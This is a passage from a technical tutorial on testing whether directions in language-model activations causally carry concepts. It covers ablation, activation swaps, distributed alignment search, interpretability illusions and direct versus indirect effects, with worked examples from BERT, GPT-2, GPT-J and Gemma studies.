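An ablation can have a similar effect in the same network. The coordinate *h₃* equals 1 on every input, so it carries no information about the class. Setting it to zero changes (1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), switches the unit on and raises the network's score for class A from 0.25 to 1.25. Mean ablation leaves *h₃* at 1, so it changes nothing.

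Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions push activations in trained networks away from their natural distribution. Projection was not among the three, and an unusual activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But some effects appear only in certain contexts, so a test on one kind of prompt can miss them. Researchers can compare edited activations with natural ones, check whether normally silent units have switched on, and repeat the test in other contexts. If the effect disappears when they bring the edited activations back into the natural range, it probably came from the unusual values. (Swapping tests have a related problem, which the next section describes.)

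General damage can lower performance without switching anything on, and it usually affects unrelated tasks too. When the tested edit removes only a few directions, removing random directions is a weak control for this damage. Rozanova and colleagues found that deleting small numbers of random directions consistently left accuracy unchanged, so even a non-specific effect would stand out against that baseline. A random change of the same length as the tested edit is a fairer comparison.

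### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention should change the target concept fully and leave other properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these goals completeness and selectivity, and measure them with separate "validation probes". They trained these probes on different data from the probes that guided the interventions, and made the labels independent to avoid the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. (Selectivity here has a different meaning from the one Hewitt and Liang gave it.)

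When an intervention removes a concept, completeness is perfect only when the validation probe gives every value of the concept the same probability. With two values, completeness is one minus twice the distance of either probability from 0.5. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. When an intervention changes singular to plural, completeness is the probability the probe gives to "plural". Selectivity is 1 − c/m, where c is the change in the probe's prediction for another property and m is the largest possible change. If the predicted probability for that property falls from 0.9 to 0.45, selectivity is 1 − 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

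The study tested six methods on BERT's subject-verb agreement. The target property was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the final layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the concept linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
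| RLACE | Removes the concept linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes its value linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes its value non-linearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Changes its value non-linearly | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Changes its value non-linearly | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Stronger interventions generally increased completeness at first, but past some point selectivity fell and reliability levelled off or declined. A weak edit therefore risks a false negative, and a strong edit risks a false positive. No method was reliable at every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, which may mean that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

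AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes activations to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary instead of projecting them onto it. The gap between the two methods' completeness scores may come more from how completeness is measured than from how much each method removes. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an activation with number removed. The score also drops when a probe is confident, even if the activations no longer carry information about number. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.95 after every removal, completeness would be only 0.1, although the probe could no longer tell singular from plural. The accuracy of a newly trained probe is therefore worth reporting as well. The study also covers only one model, one task and two properties,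 so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

### What an ablation result supports

The conclusions below apply to the layer, token positions and inputs that researchers tested. Each further check rules out some explanations but leaves others open.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Null: removing one direction leaves the behaviour unchanged | The behaviour does not need that direction, given everything else in the network | The model uses the concept along another direction, or later components compensate |
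| Null, and new linear probes can no longer read the concept | The behaviour does not need linearly readable information about the concept at this point | The model uses a non-linear encoding, a copy at another token, or a backup |
| Null, and non-linear probes fail at all relevant tokens, removing a feature the model is known to use does lower performance, and holding later components fixed reveals no hidden loss | The model probably does not need the concept for this behaviour | The probes missed an encoding, or components compensated for an indirect effect |
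| Positive: removal changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on something that the edit removed or disturbed | The cause is a correlated feature, an unusual activation or general damage |
| Positive, and random edits of equal rank and equal length do much less | The effect is specific to what the edit removed | The edit removed a correlated feature, or switched on a normally silent part of the network |
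| Positive, and the effect also survives balanced labels, edited activations stay in the normal range, unrelated tasks are unharmed, and a model known not to use the concept is unaffected | The model probably uses the concept for this behaviour | Other routes contribute too, or an unmeasured correlated feature explains part of the effect |

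## Testing a direction by swapping activations

An ablation shows only that a behaviour changes when something is missing, and many kinds of damage can change it. Swapping allows a more specific prediction. If a direction carries a concept that the model uses, replacing one input's activation component along that direction with another input's should make the model respond as if the concept had changed.

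### The interchange intervention

For an interchange intervention, researchers choose two inputs that differ in the concept, a base and a source. They run the network on both, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and replace the base's component along a unit vector *u* with the source's:

*edited activation = base + (u · source − u · base)u*

To test a direction *u*, researchers replace the component along *u* of one activation (the base) with that of another (the source), then run the remaining layers on the edited activation. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8), a base of (5, 0) has a component of 3 and a source of (0, 10) has a component of 8. The swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base, which gives (8, 4). This changes the base's component along *u* to 8 and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. To swap a subspace with several dimensions, researchers replace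 the base's projection onto it in the same way. Vig and colleagues used this method on single neurons, replacing a neuron's value for "nurse" with its value for "man".

A swap is less likely than a deletion to succeed by accident. General damage can lower accuracy, but it rarely changes the output to the specific answer that matches the concept's value in the source input. The inserted component is also one that the network produces on some input, as in resampling. Researchers can run a control by swapping between two inputs with the same value of the concept, which should not change the output.

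In the toy cases, suppose the base has *z* = −1, the source has *z* = +1, and both have the same noise *n*. The model classifies the base as positive 16% of the time and the source as positive 84% of the time. In case B, swapping along the probe's weight vector leaves the base's rate at 16%, because the model does not use the coordinate this changes. In case A, the same swap moves the first coordinate from *n* − 1 to *n*, halfway to the source's value, and the rate rises to 50%.

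Swapping along the pattern gives 84% in both cases. When two inputs differ only in the concept, the whole difference between their activations lies along the pattern, so the swap turns the base's activation into the source's. The 84% in case B therefore doesn't show which of the two coordinates the model reads.

### Gender directions in GPT-J

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger used swaps to compare ways of finding a gender direction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. A typical pair of inputs was "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". At every token, Roger combined the activation's component along the candidate direction from one sentence with the rest of the activation from the other. Roger then measured the probability of a gender-associated next word, such as "pink".

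The success rate is 0 if the swap leaves this probability at its base value and 1 if the swap brings it to the source's value, with scores in between measured on a logarithmic scale. If "pink" has a probability of 0.1% on the base and 10% on the source, a swap that raises it to 1% scores 0.5.

The directions came from sentences such as "She took" and "He took", which the model continues with "her" or "his". Directions from ordinary probes did barely better on this test than the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he", which also did poorly. RLACE, which looks for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the two classes, did much better. Of these methods, only RLACE also worked on harder sentences, such as the one about colours, and to some extent in French.

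Roger then skipped the classifier and trained a direction on the swap itself. This method, Causal Direction Extraction, uses gradient descent to find the direction for which the model's predictions after a swap most closely match its predictions on the source. It slightly outperformed RLACE, and its directions also worked on the harder sentences and in French. Success on the swap is expected because the method optimised for it. The French result is better evidence because training used only English.

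Results varied with the concept and the model. A direction for left-wing and right-wing politics did not work well, and a direction for whether the prompt was full of false statements worked only partly. Ordinary probes did better on gender in the older GPT-2 than in GPT-J.

The post lists three limits of the test:

- It needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. If they differ in other ways, even the right direction can get a low score.
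- It doesn't penalise a direction for carrying more than the concept. Swapping the entire activation would get a perfect score.
- Success on one set of sentences doesn't guarantee success on others.

In a later edit, Roger reported being less excited about the technique after two more experiments, which showed that the third limit matters. Causal Direction Extraction did much worse on pairs made by automatically swapping pronouns and names in ordinary web text, while methods that remove the difference between class averages, including LEACE, still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. The negative result for probes is limited too, since it covers one concept tested in depth and a small set of handwritten templates. But the later experiments show that training a direction on swaps creates a new proxy, because a high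 swap score on the training templates poorly predicted the direction's effect on ordinary text.

### Distributed alignment search

The best-known method for training on swaps is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers state a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, and predict what the model would answer if only that variable changed. DAS starts with a random subspace and swaps the part of the activations that lies in it between many pairs of inputs. It then adjusts the subspace by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the outputs match the predictions.

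*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) applied DAS to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal marking which name to ignore, based on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name.

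The hypothesised variable is this position signal. If the source is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", its signal is to ignore the first name. Inserting that signal into the base, where Mary comes first, should make the model ignore Mary and wrongly answer "John". The test is demanding because a successful swap produces an answer that the model gives on neither input by itself. When the names come in the same order in both inputs, the training objective instead rewards keeping the correct answer.

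DAS can select any direction that makes the swap succeed, so it can find directions that a probe would miss, as well as directions that work for the wrong reason.

### A swap can open a dormant route

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is 0 on every natural input. Neither coordinate passes the concept on, so swapping either one alone between two natural inputs does not change the model's output.

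A swap along the diagonal, *u* = (1, 1)/√2, replaces the base's component along *u* with the source's. For the source (1, 0) and the base (−1, 0), these components are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate to change the second, which affects the output. The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never takes naturally. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

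They built a small network in which this swap has exactly the same effect on the output as a real one. The network turns a number *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals *x*. The signal reaches the output through the third coordinate. But swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the source *x* = 1 into the base *x* = −1 gives the activation (0, 1, −1), and the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. This is the source's output, although the third coordinate still has the base's value.

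Deleting a direction can mislead in the same way. Projecting (1, 1, 0)/√2 out of (*x*, 0, *x*) leaves (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes −*x* + *x* = 0. The direction looks completely necessary because removing it moves the dormant second coordinate from 0 to −*x*/2, which cancels the real signal from the third.

To test whether trained networks allow this, Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the feed-forward block of layer 8 in GPT-2 Small. The block sits between the heads that write the position signal and those that read it, but Kevin Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. It converts 3,072 internal activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, can vary without changing the outputs. Makelov and colleagues compared the result with DAS on the residual stream, which does carry the signal.

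The main measure is the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What researchers swap | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers that flip to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
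| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that does not | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the first two rows, replacing the entire layer with the source's values slightly helped the model give the correct name, but replacing one direction within that layer removed nearly half of its preference for that name. If the direction carried the signal in normal operation, swapping the whole layer should have had a similar effect, unless the rest of the layer cancels the direction's effect.

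The next two rows fit the toy example. The unread part has no effect alone, and the part that can affect the output has much less effect alone than both parts have together. The researchers also found that the swap pushed the layer's output well outside its usual range along the direction that the later heads use.

The residual-stream direction passed the corresponding checks. Its effect was in line with that of swapping the whole stream, and removing its unread part lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A direction computed from the gradient of the later heads' attention, without a search over swaps, also had an effect of 111.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider subspace swaps safer in the residual stream than inside a feed-forward layer, and do not reject the method in general.

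The same mechanism may explain why a common method for editing facts in language models works even at layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. The method makes a small, rank-one change to one layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant route.

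### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the proposed check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger also led the work on DAS.

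The small network shows why the definition is hard to pin down. Its output can be split into contributions along three perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Component of the activation | Weight in the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | *x*/√2 | √2 | *x* |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | *x*/√2 | −√2 | −*x* |
| (0, 0, 1) | *x* | 1 | *x* |

On this view, the supposedly illusory direction does carry *x* to the output, but another direction normally cancels its contribution. The algebra is equally consistent with calling the first direction the real route and saying that the other two cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions.

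They argue that trained networks are different because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. Their results also suggest that a direction of this kind exists in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. They find it implausible that all these layers hold pairs of real signals that cancel exactly.

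The dispute also depends on how large an effect a swap must have to count as a success. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, so a researcher who counted flipped answers would probably have dismissed it. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects this large would together reverse the answer.

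If swapping one direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it, the single-direction result does not show how the component normally contributes to the behaviour. This holds even if the direction is a real signal that something else cancels, because the component would still have almost no net effect.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

DAS looks for a linear subspace, which limits the ways it can succeed. One could instead pass each activation through a flexible non-linear function, called an alignment map, swap one coordinate of the result, and pass it back through the inverse function. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map could work like a lookup table, assigning each activation a value of the hypothesised variable so that every swap produces an activation from which the network gives the desired answer. The swap would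 then succeed because of the map, regardless of what the network computes.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) generalizes this result by proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any neural network with any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found maps that gave perfect swap accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

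Flexible maps therefore have the same weakness as flexible probes, which can learn the labels themselves. A linear map is less flexible, but the feed-forward result shows that making the map linear is not enough to prevent the problem. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network, much as they do for probes, and distrust a method that succeeds there.

### The readout-mediator angle

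*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) proposes a general test of whether a probe reads what a model uses, which is to measure the angle between the probe's subspace and the one found by a causal method. In the main experiment, Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional activations, was given questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. It answered 42% of them correctly.

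The probe used activations at layer 1 to predict the day of the year as a point on a circle, so that December 31st lies next to January 1st. It explained 98% of the variance in held-out data, but deleting its directions reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Deleting a four-dimensional subspace that the researchers had trained at the same layer reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%. The two subspaces were nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 88°. In three other models with up to nine billion parameters, accuracy started between 44% and 51%. Deleting a trained subspace reduced it to at most 6%, while deleting random subspaces had almost no effect.

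Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads a direction unrelated to the model's computation, and that monitors built on probes may have the same problem. There is a strong case against treating the probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses this direction, because a similar probe on Pythia 1.4B already had an R² of 0.956 before the model was trained, compared with 0.998 at the end of training. As with the untrained version of ELMo, the probe needs only activations that differ from word to word.

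The deletion result is also evidence that the model does not depend on the probe's directions at layer 1. Removing four dimensions with INLP did not lower accuracy, and removing four with LEACE raised it by one point. The date may still reach later layers by other routes, so these results don't rule out that the model uses it.

The angle adds little to this evidence, because random directions in a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular. For two random subspaces with *k* dimensions each in a space of *d* dimensions, the average squared cosine of the angles between them is *k*/*d*. With *k* = 2 and *d* = 2,304, the typical cosine is √(2/2,304) = 0.03, which corresponds to 88.3°. An angle of 88° therefore shows that the probe is no closer to the trained subspace than a random subspace would be, but not how much the model depends on what the probe reads.

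The study's supplement contains a direct counterexample. It lists several other four-dimensional subspaces, with each one's angle to the trained subspace and the effect of deleting it.

| Subspace | Average angle to the trained subspace | Accuracy lost when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6° expected | 0.04 points |
| INLP | 88.1° | 0 points |
| LEACE | 86.8° | None (a gain of 1 point) |
| Directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 points |
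| Gradient of the model's error | 85.3° | 5 points |

The LEACE directions and the directions of greatest variance lie at almost the same angle, but deleting one set helped slightly, while deleting the other removed nearly half of the model's accuracy. Fadnavis and colleagues note that a subspace perpendicular to the trained one can still affect the output by other routes.

They also derive a bound that is meant to connect the angle with the effect of a deletion:

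*average squared change in the output ≤ L²σ² × sum of squared cosines*

Here *L* limits how steeply the output can change, and *σ*² is the variance of the activations in each direction. The bound assumes that the output depends on the activation only through the trained subspace, and that activations vary equally in all directions. The second assumption fails badly. When the researchers averaged the activations for each of the 365 days, about 12 directions accounted for most of the variance between days.

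When activations vary more along some directions than others, deleting a direction can have a large effect even if its cosine with the direction the model uses is small. If the cosine is 0.03, deleting a component of size 1 shifts the activation by 0.03 along the model's direction, but deleting a component of size 30 shifts it by 0.9. This may be why deleting the directions of greatest variance did so much damage. The researchers got similar values when they repeated the angle measurement on activations rescaled to equalise their variance, but the bound still doesn't apply to deletions from the original activations.

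### What the trained subspace carries

More importantly, it is unclear whether the trained subspace is a mediator at all. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but they trained the subspace by ablation, without swapping activations. At each step, they deleted the current subspace, measured the model's error on the correct answer, and adjusted the subspace. The main text describes this as minimising the error, which would favour a subspace whose removal does little harm. The supplement's list of symbols instead gives the aim as maximising the error, and only this fits the results.

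Training on ablation selects the direction that most damages the model's answers when removed. Roger had tried something similar for gender in GPT-2, searching for a direction whose deletion made the model's answers worse but preserved its predictions on unrelated text. The resulting direction never came close to the one trained on swaps. It was also worse at removing the gap between "her" and "his" on new sentences, even though that test used ablation. Roger suggests this is partly because the objective rewards making some correct answers extremely improbable, which goes beyond removing what the model knows about gender.

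The date experiment shows signs of this. Deleting the trained subspace increased the model's error by about 69 units of negative log-probability, so the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. A model that had lost only the date information and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have an error of only ln 365, or about 5.9. In one evaluation described in the supplement, the ablated model never began its answer with a readable whole number. Its accuracy was 0% because it had stopped giving durations at all.

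The deletion was also a large edit. It removed a component about 19% as long as the activation, compared with 4% for random subspaces and 3% for the probe's. The random controls therefore matched the number of dimensions but not the length removed. Deleting the four trained directions one at a time increased the error by a total of 1.16, while deleting them together increased it by 68.8. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret this as cooperation between the directions. The joint deletion could also have changed the activations so much that later layers stopped working normally, or opened a dormant route as in the three-coordinate network.

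Their control tasks are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the deletion damages everything. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, but fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on 80 questions about what remains after taking items away. In a separate test, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for all arithmetic and trivia prompts and for 85% of ordinary sentences. The trained subspace matters more for the date questions than for these tasks.

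But its effect may depend on how those questions are worded as well as on what they ask. On differently worded date questions, the same deletion roughly halved accuracy, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

The sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the subspace raise the same doubt. The researchers found that these features respond to "is" and other forms of "to be", and more to ordinary sentences containing "is" than to date questions. In the date prompts, the activation's share in the subspace was about 5% at the names of months and about 11% at the final "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The researchers describe these features as a grammatical frame for the calculation. If the model needs this frame to answer, deleting it would reduce accuracy to zero even if it contained nothing about dates. However, the subspace also aligned with the input vectors for January, February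 and March, which is some evidence that it does contain information about dates.

Another experiment was meant to show that a probe can miss a change in the model's calculation. The researchers shifted activations within the trained subspace by the equivalent of 71 days, while the probe's reading was off by only 5.7 days. However, they measured the 71 days by comparing positions within the subspace and did not check whether the model's answers changed. They had also made the probe's directions perpendicular to the subspace beforehand, so the probe could not have detected the shift.

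An interchange intervention would test the claim more directly. Researchers could run the model on a question whose answer is 99 days and, at every token, replace the four-dimensional component of its activations with the one from a question whose answer is 30 days and whose wording is the same except for the dates. If the subspace encodes the dates, the model should answer 30. If it encodes a grammatical frame that both questions share, the model should still answer 99.

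## When a direction explains part of a behaviour

Tests of a direction often show only a partial effect on a behaviour. A swap may lower a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer, or an ablation may remove two thirds of an effect. Such a result can be clearly interpreted as the share of the behaviour that the direction explains only if the direction and the other routes through the network act independently, and often they don't.

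### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" again, and let the output be the log-odds of "he" over "she". The prompt affects this output through the activation's component along the tested direction and through everything else in the network. By running one prompt with the component from the other, researchers can vary the two separately, which gives four outputs. With hypothetical numbers, they might be:

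| | Component from "nurse" | Component from "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else from "nurse" | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else from "man" | 2 | 6 |

The 0 and the 6 come from ordinary runs, and the 4 and the 2 come from interchange interventions. Three differences matter:

*total effect = 6 − 0 = 6* (everything changes)
*indirect effect = 4 − 0 = 4* (only the tested component changes)
*direct effect = 2 − 0 = 2* (everything except the tested component changes)

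"Direct" here means only that the effect bypasses the tested direction. The effect may still pass through many layers, unlike a layer's direct effect on a logit in the work on self-repair.

These definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001. In this example the indirect and direct effects add up to the total, so the direction carries 4/6, or 67%, of the effect. Now suppose the last output is 9 instead of 6. The indirect effect is still 4 and the direct effect is still 2, but the total is 9. The missing part is the interaction:

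*interaction = 9 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 3*

The shares are now 44% and 22%, and the remaining third appears only when both routes change together. The two shares add up to 100% only if this interaction is zero.

Pearl proved that, with or without an interaction, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Changing "man" back to "nurse" while keeping the component from "man" lowers the output from 9 to 4, a direct effect of −5. The indirect effect is 4, so the total effect is 4 − (−5) = 9. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

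Some researchers define the indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) subtracts the output with only the direct route changed from the output with both routes changed. That gives 9 − 2 = 7 here, so the direction's share is 78% instead of 44%. The extra 3 is the interaction, which this definition assigns entirely to the tested route. Because the share depends on the definition, a report should state which one it uses.

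Because of the interaction, the direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when a treatment works. Pearl describes a patient who is cured by a drug that works only with aspirin, and who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The direct effect is measured with aspirin intake held at its untreated level, which is none. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero.

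Pearl calls these effects natural because the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two conditions. To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher instead fixes the mediator at a chosen value. For this patient, the drug has no natural direct effect, but it has a controlled direct effect if the researcher fixes aspirin at a normal dose. Mean ablation works like the controlled version. If researchers set the component to the same average for "nurse" and "man" and the model still responds differently to them, the difference must have travelled by another route. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct route.

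Vig and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the direct effect and the indirect effect through attention heads nearly summed to the total effect, although nothing guarantees this in a non-linear model. The effects of changing heads one at a time also nearly summed to the effect of changing them all together. But in GPT-2 Small, changing all neurons at the profession word had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time summed to only 4.0. They conclude that neurons amplify one another.

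Some of that gap may come from the measurement scale. Vig and colleagues measured an effect as the proportional change in the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose ten neurons each multiply this ratio by 1.6. Each has an effect of 0.6 alone, for a sum of 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, the ten contributions would add. The attention experiment used different sentences, on which the total effect in GPT-2 Small was only about 0.25. Proportional and logarithmic changes are nearly equal at that size, so the attention effects were more likely to add up.

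### Three ways for two routes to combine

Ablation removes one route to a behaviour and leaves the rest intact. Researchers can also start with all routes removed and restore one. The two procedures can give very different values for a direction's share of the behaviour, as three examples show. In each, A is the tested direction and B is the only other route.

| | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A's share by removal | A's share by restoration |
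|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contributions add | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first example, a model prefers the right answer by a logit margin of 6, of which A supplies 4 and B supplies 2. Ablating A reduces the margin by 67%, to 2. The margin is still positive, so the model's answer doesn't change. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one falls from 99.8% to 88.1%. The measured effect of the ablation is therefore 67%, 12 percentage points or zero, depending on whether the researcher reports margins, probabilities or accuracy.

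On the same model, a swap can appear to have a much larger effect. If the source input makes A contribute −4 instead of 4, the margin becomes 2 − 4 = −2 and the answer flips. Swapping would then flip every answer while removal would flip none, although both act on the same direction.

The remaining margin of 2 may have nothing to do with the concept, because the model might favour one of the two words by that amount in every context. In that case, an input with the opposite concept would have a margin of −4 + 2 = −2, the total effect of changing the concept would be 8, and A would mediate all of it. If B also carries the concept, the opposite input has a margin of −6, the total effect is 12, and A mediates 8 of that, or 67%. Running the model on both kinds of input can distinguish these cases, which an ablation on only one kind cannot do.

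In the second example, the model shows a behaviour if either A or B is active. Removing only one changes nothing, so each appears to explain 0%, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. In the third, the behaviour requires both, so each explains 100% and the shares add to 200%. The shares also add to 200% when A causes B and B causes the behaviour.

Reporting a direction's removal share and restoration share separately is more informative than averaging them. In both examples, the average would be 50% for each direction, so the averages would add to one, but two opposite arrangements would look identical. A restoration share well above the removal share suggests backup routes, and the reverse suggests that the direction works only in combination with others. Rozanova and colleagues tested restoration by keeping a few directions and deleting everything else. Ten directions can be kept or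 removed in 1,024 combinations, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.

### A partial effect on every input or a full effect on some

Suppose ten inputs each have a margin of 5, and removing a direction lowers the average margin to 3, a drop of 40%. Every margin may have fallen to 3, in which case the direction supplies two fifths of the support for every answer. Or four margins may have fallen to 0 while six stayed at 5. The direction then supplies all of the support for four answers and none for the other six, so the model probably handles the two groups differently.

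If ablating a direction changes a behaviour score by an average of −2 across ten inputs, the change could be −2 on every input, or −5 on four inputs and 0 on the other six. If the changes form two groups, researchers can look for what the affected inputs have in common, such as a topic or a language, and then predict which new inputs the ablation will affect. Testing the prediction helps rule out coincidence, since any set of ten inputs will contain some pattern that happens to fit.

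Counting flipped answers is a poor substitute for measuring changes in margin. If ten inputs have margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and a direction contributes 4.5 to each, removing the direction flips only the four answers with the smallest margins. Judging by flips, the direction appears to affect only 40% of inputs, although it contributed equally to all ten.

Some behaviours have no obvious margin. A reply either is a refusal or isn't, and a model that always picks its most likely next word gives only one reply per prompt. Researchers can instead sample many replies to each prompt. If the overall refusal rate is 60%, for example, they can then check whether the model refuses every prompt 60% of the time or refuses 60% of the prompts every time and the rest never.

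### What a remainder can mean

When removing a direction leaves part of a behaviour in place, there are at least five possible reasons, each with its own test.

| Reason | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model also uses other directions at the same place | Fit new directions to the edited activations and remove those too | The effect grows by more than it does with extra random directions |
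| The concept also travels through other layers or tokens | Fit and remove directions there, alone and together with the first | Joint removal takes away much of the remainder |
| Part of the code is non-linear | Train a non-linear probe after complete linear erasure, then swap whole activations between inputs that differ only in the concept | The probe succeeds, and the whole swap does much more than any linear subspace |
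| The estimated direction is slightly wrong | Re-estimate it from more data, or from separate halves of the data | The two halves disagree, and a better estimate has a larger effect |
| The behaviour consists of several mechanisms | Compare the effect input by input | The effect is large on an identifiable kind of input and absent on others |

An error in the estimated direction can matter more than the cosine suggests. Suppose the model uses one direction, the researcher tests another, and the cosine between them is *ρ*. If the concept shifts activations only along the model's direction, removing the tested direction cancels a fraction *ρ*² of that shift. A cosine of 0.87 therefore leaves 24% of the shift in place, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%.

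Several of these reasons can apply at once, and self-repair can make the unexplained part of the effect look larger than it normally is. Swapping the whole activation at the same layer and tokens gives a useful upper limit, because a direction normally shouldn't transmit more of the concept than the activation that contains it. If the whole swap produces only 75% of the total effect, the other 25% goes through elsewhere, and searching for more directions there won't find it. A single direction that clearly exceeds the limit is a warning sign, as the dormant routes in GPT-2 showed.

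### The sentiment direction

The clearest measurements of a partial effect come from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They fitted one direction to separate positive from negative text, using simple templates such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and then tested it on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

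The ablation used Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing a swap-trained direction at every token and layer reduced the average logit difference between the right and wrong labels by 71% and accuracy by 38 points, to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance (38 of 50 points). Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

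Much of this sentiment information is located at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment themselves. Removing the direction only at commas lowered the logit difference by 18% and accuracy by 18 points. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through commas. The share is about a quarter (18 out of 71) when measured by the logit difference. Reading either figure as a share assumes that commas and other tokens don't interact.

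Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation had almost the same effect, reducing the logit difference by 17% and accuracy by 19 points. So anything else the model stored at the commas made little further difference to this task.

In one experiment by Tigges and colleagues, the shares do add up. The model read short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and predicted how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers swapped information between stories with opposite preferences. Swapping it across the whole phrase that states the preference, including the comma, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Swapping it only at the comma lowered the difference by 37%, and swapping it only in the rest of the phrase lowered it by 38%. They had fixed the attention patterns so that the model could not respond by attending less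 to the commas, which removed one of the main ways the two routes could interact.

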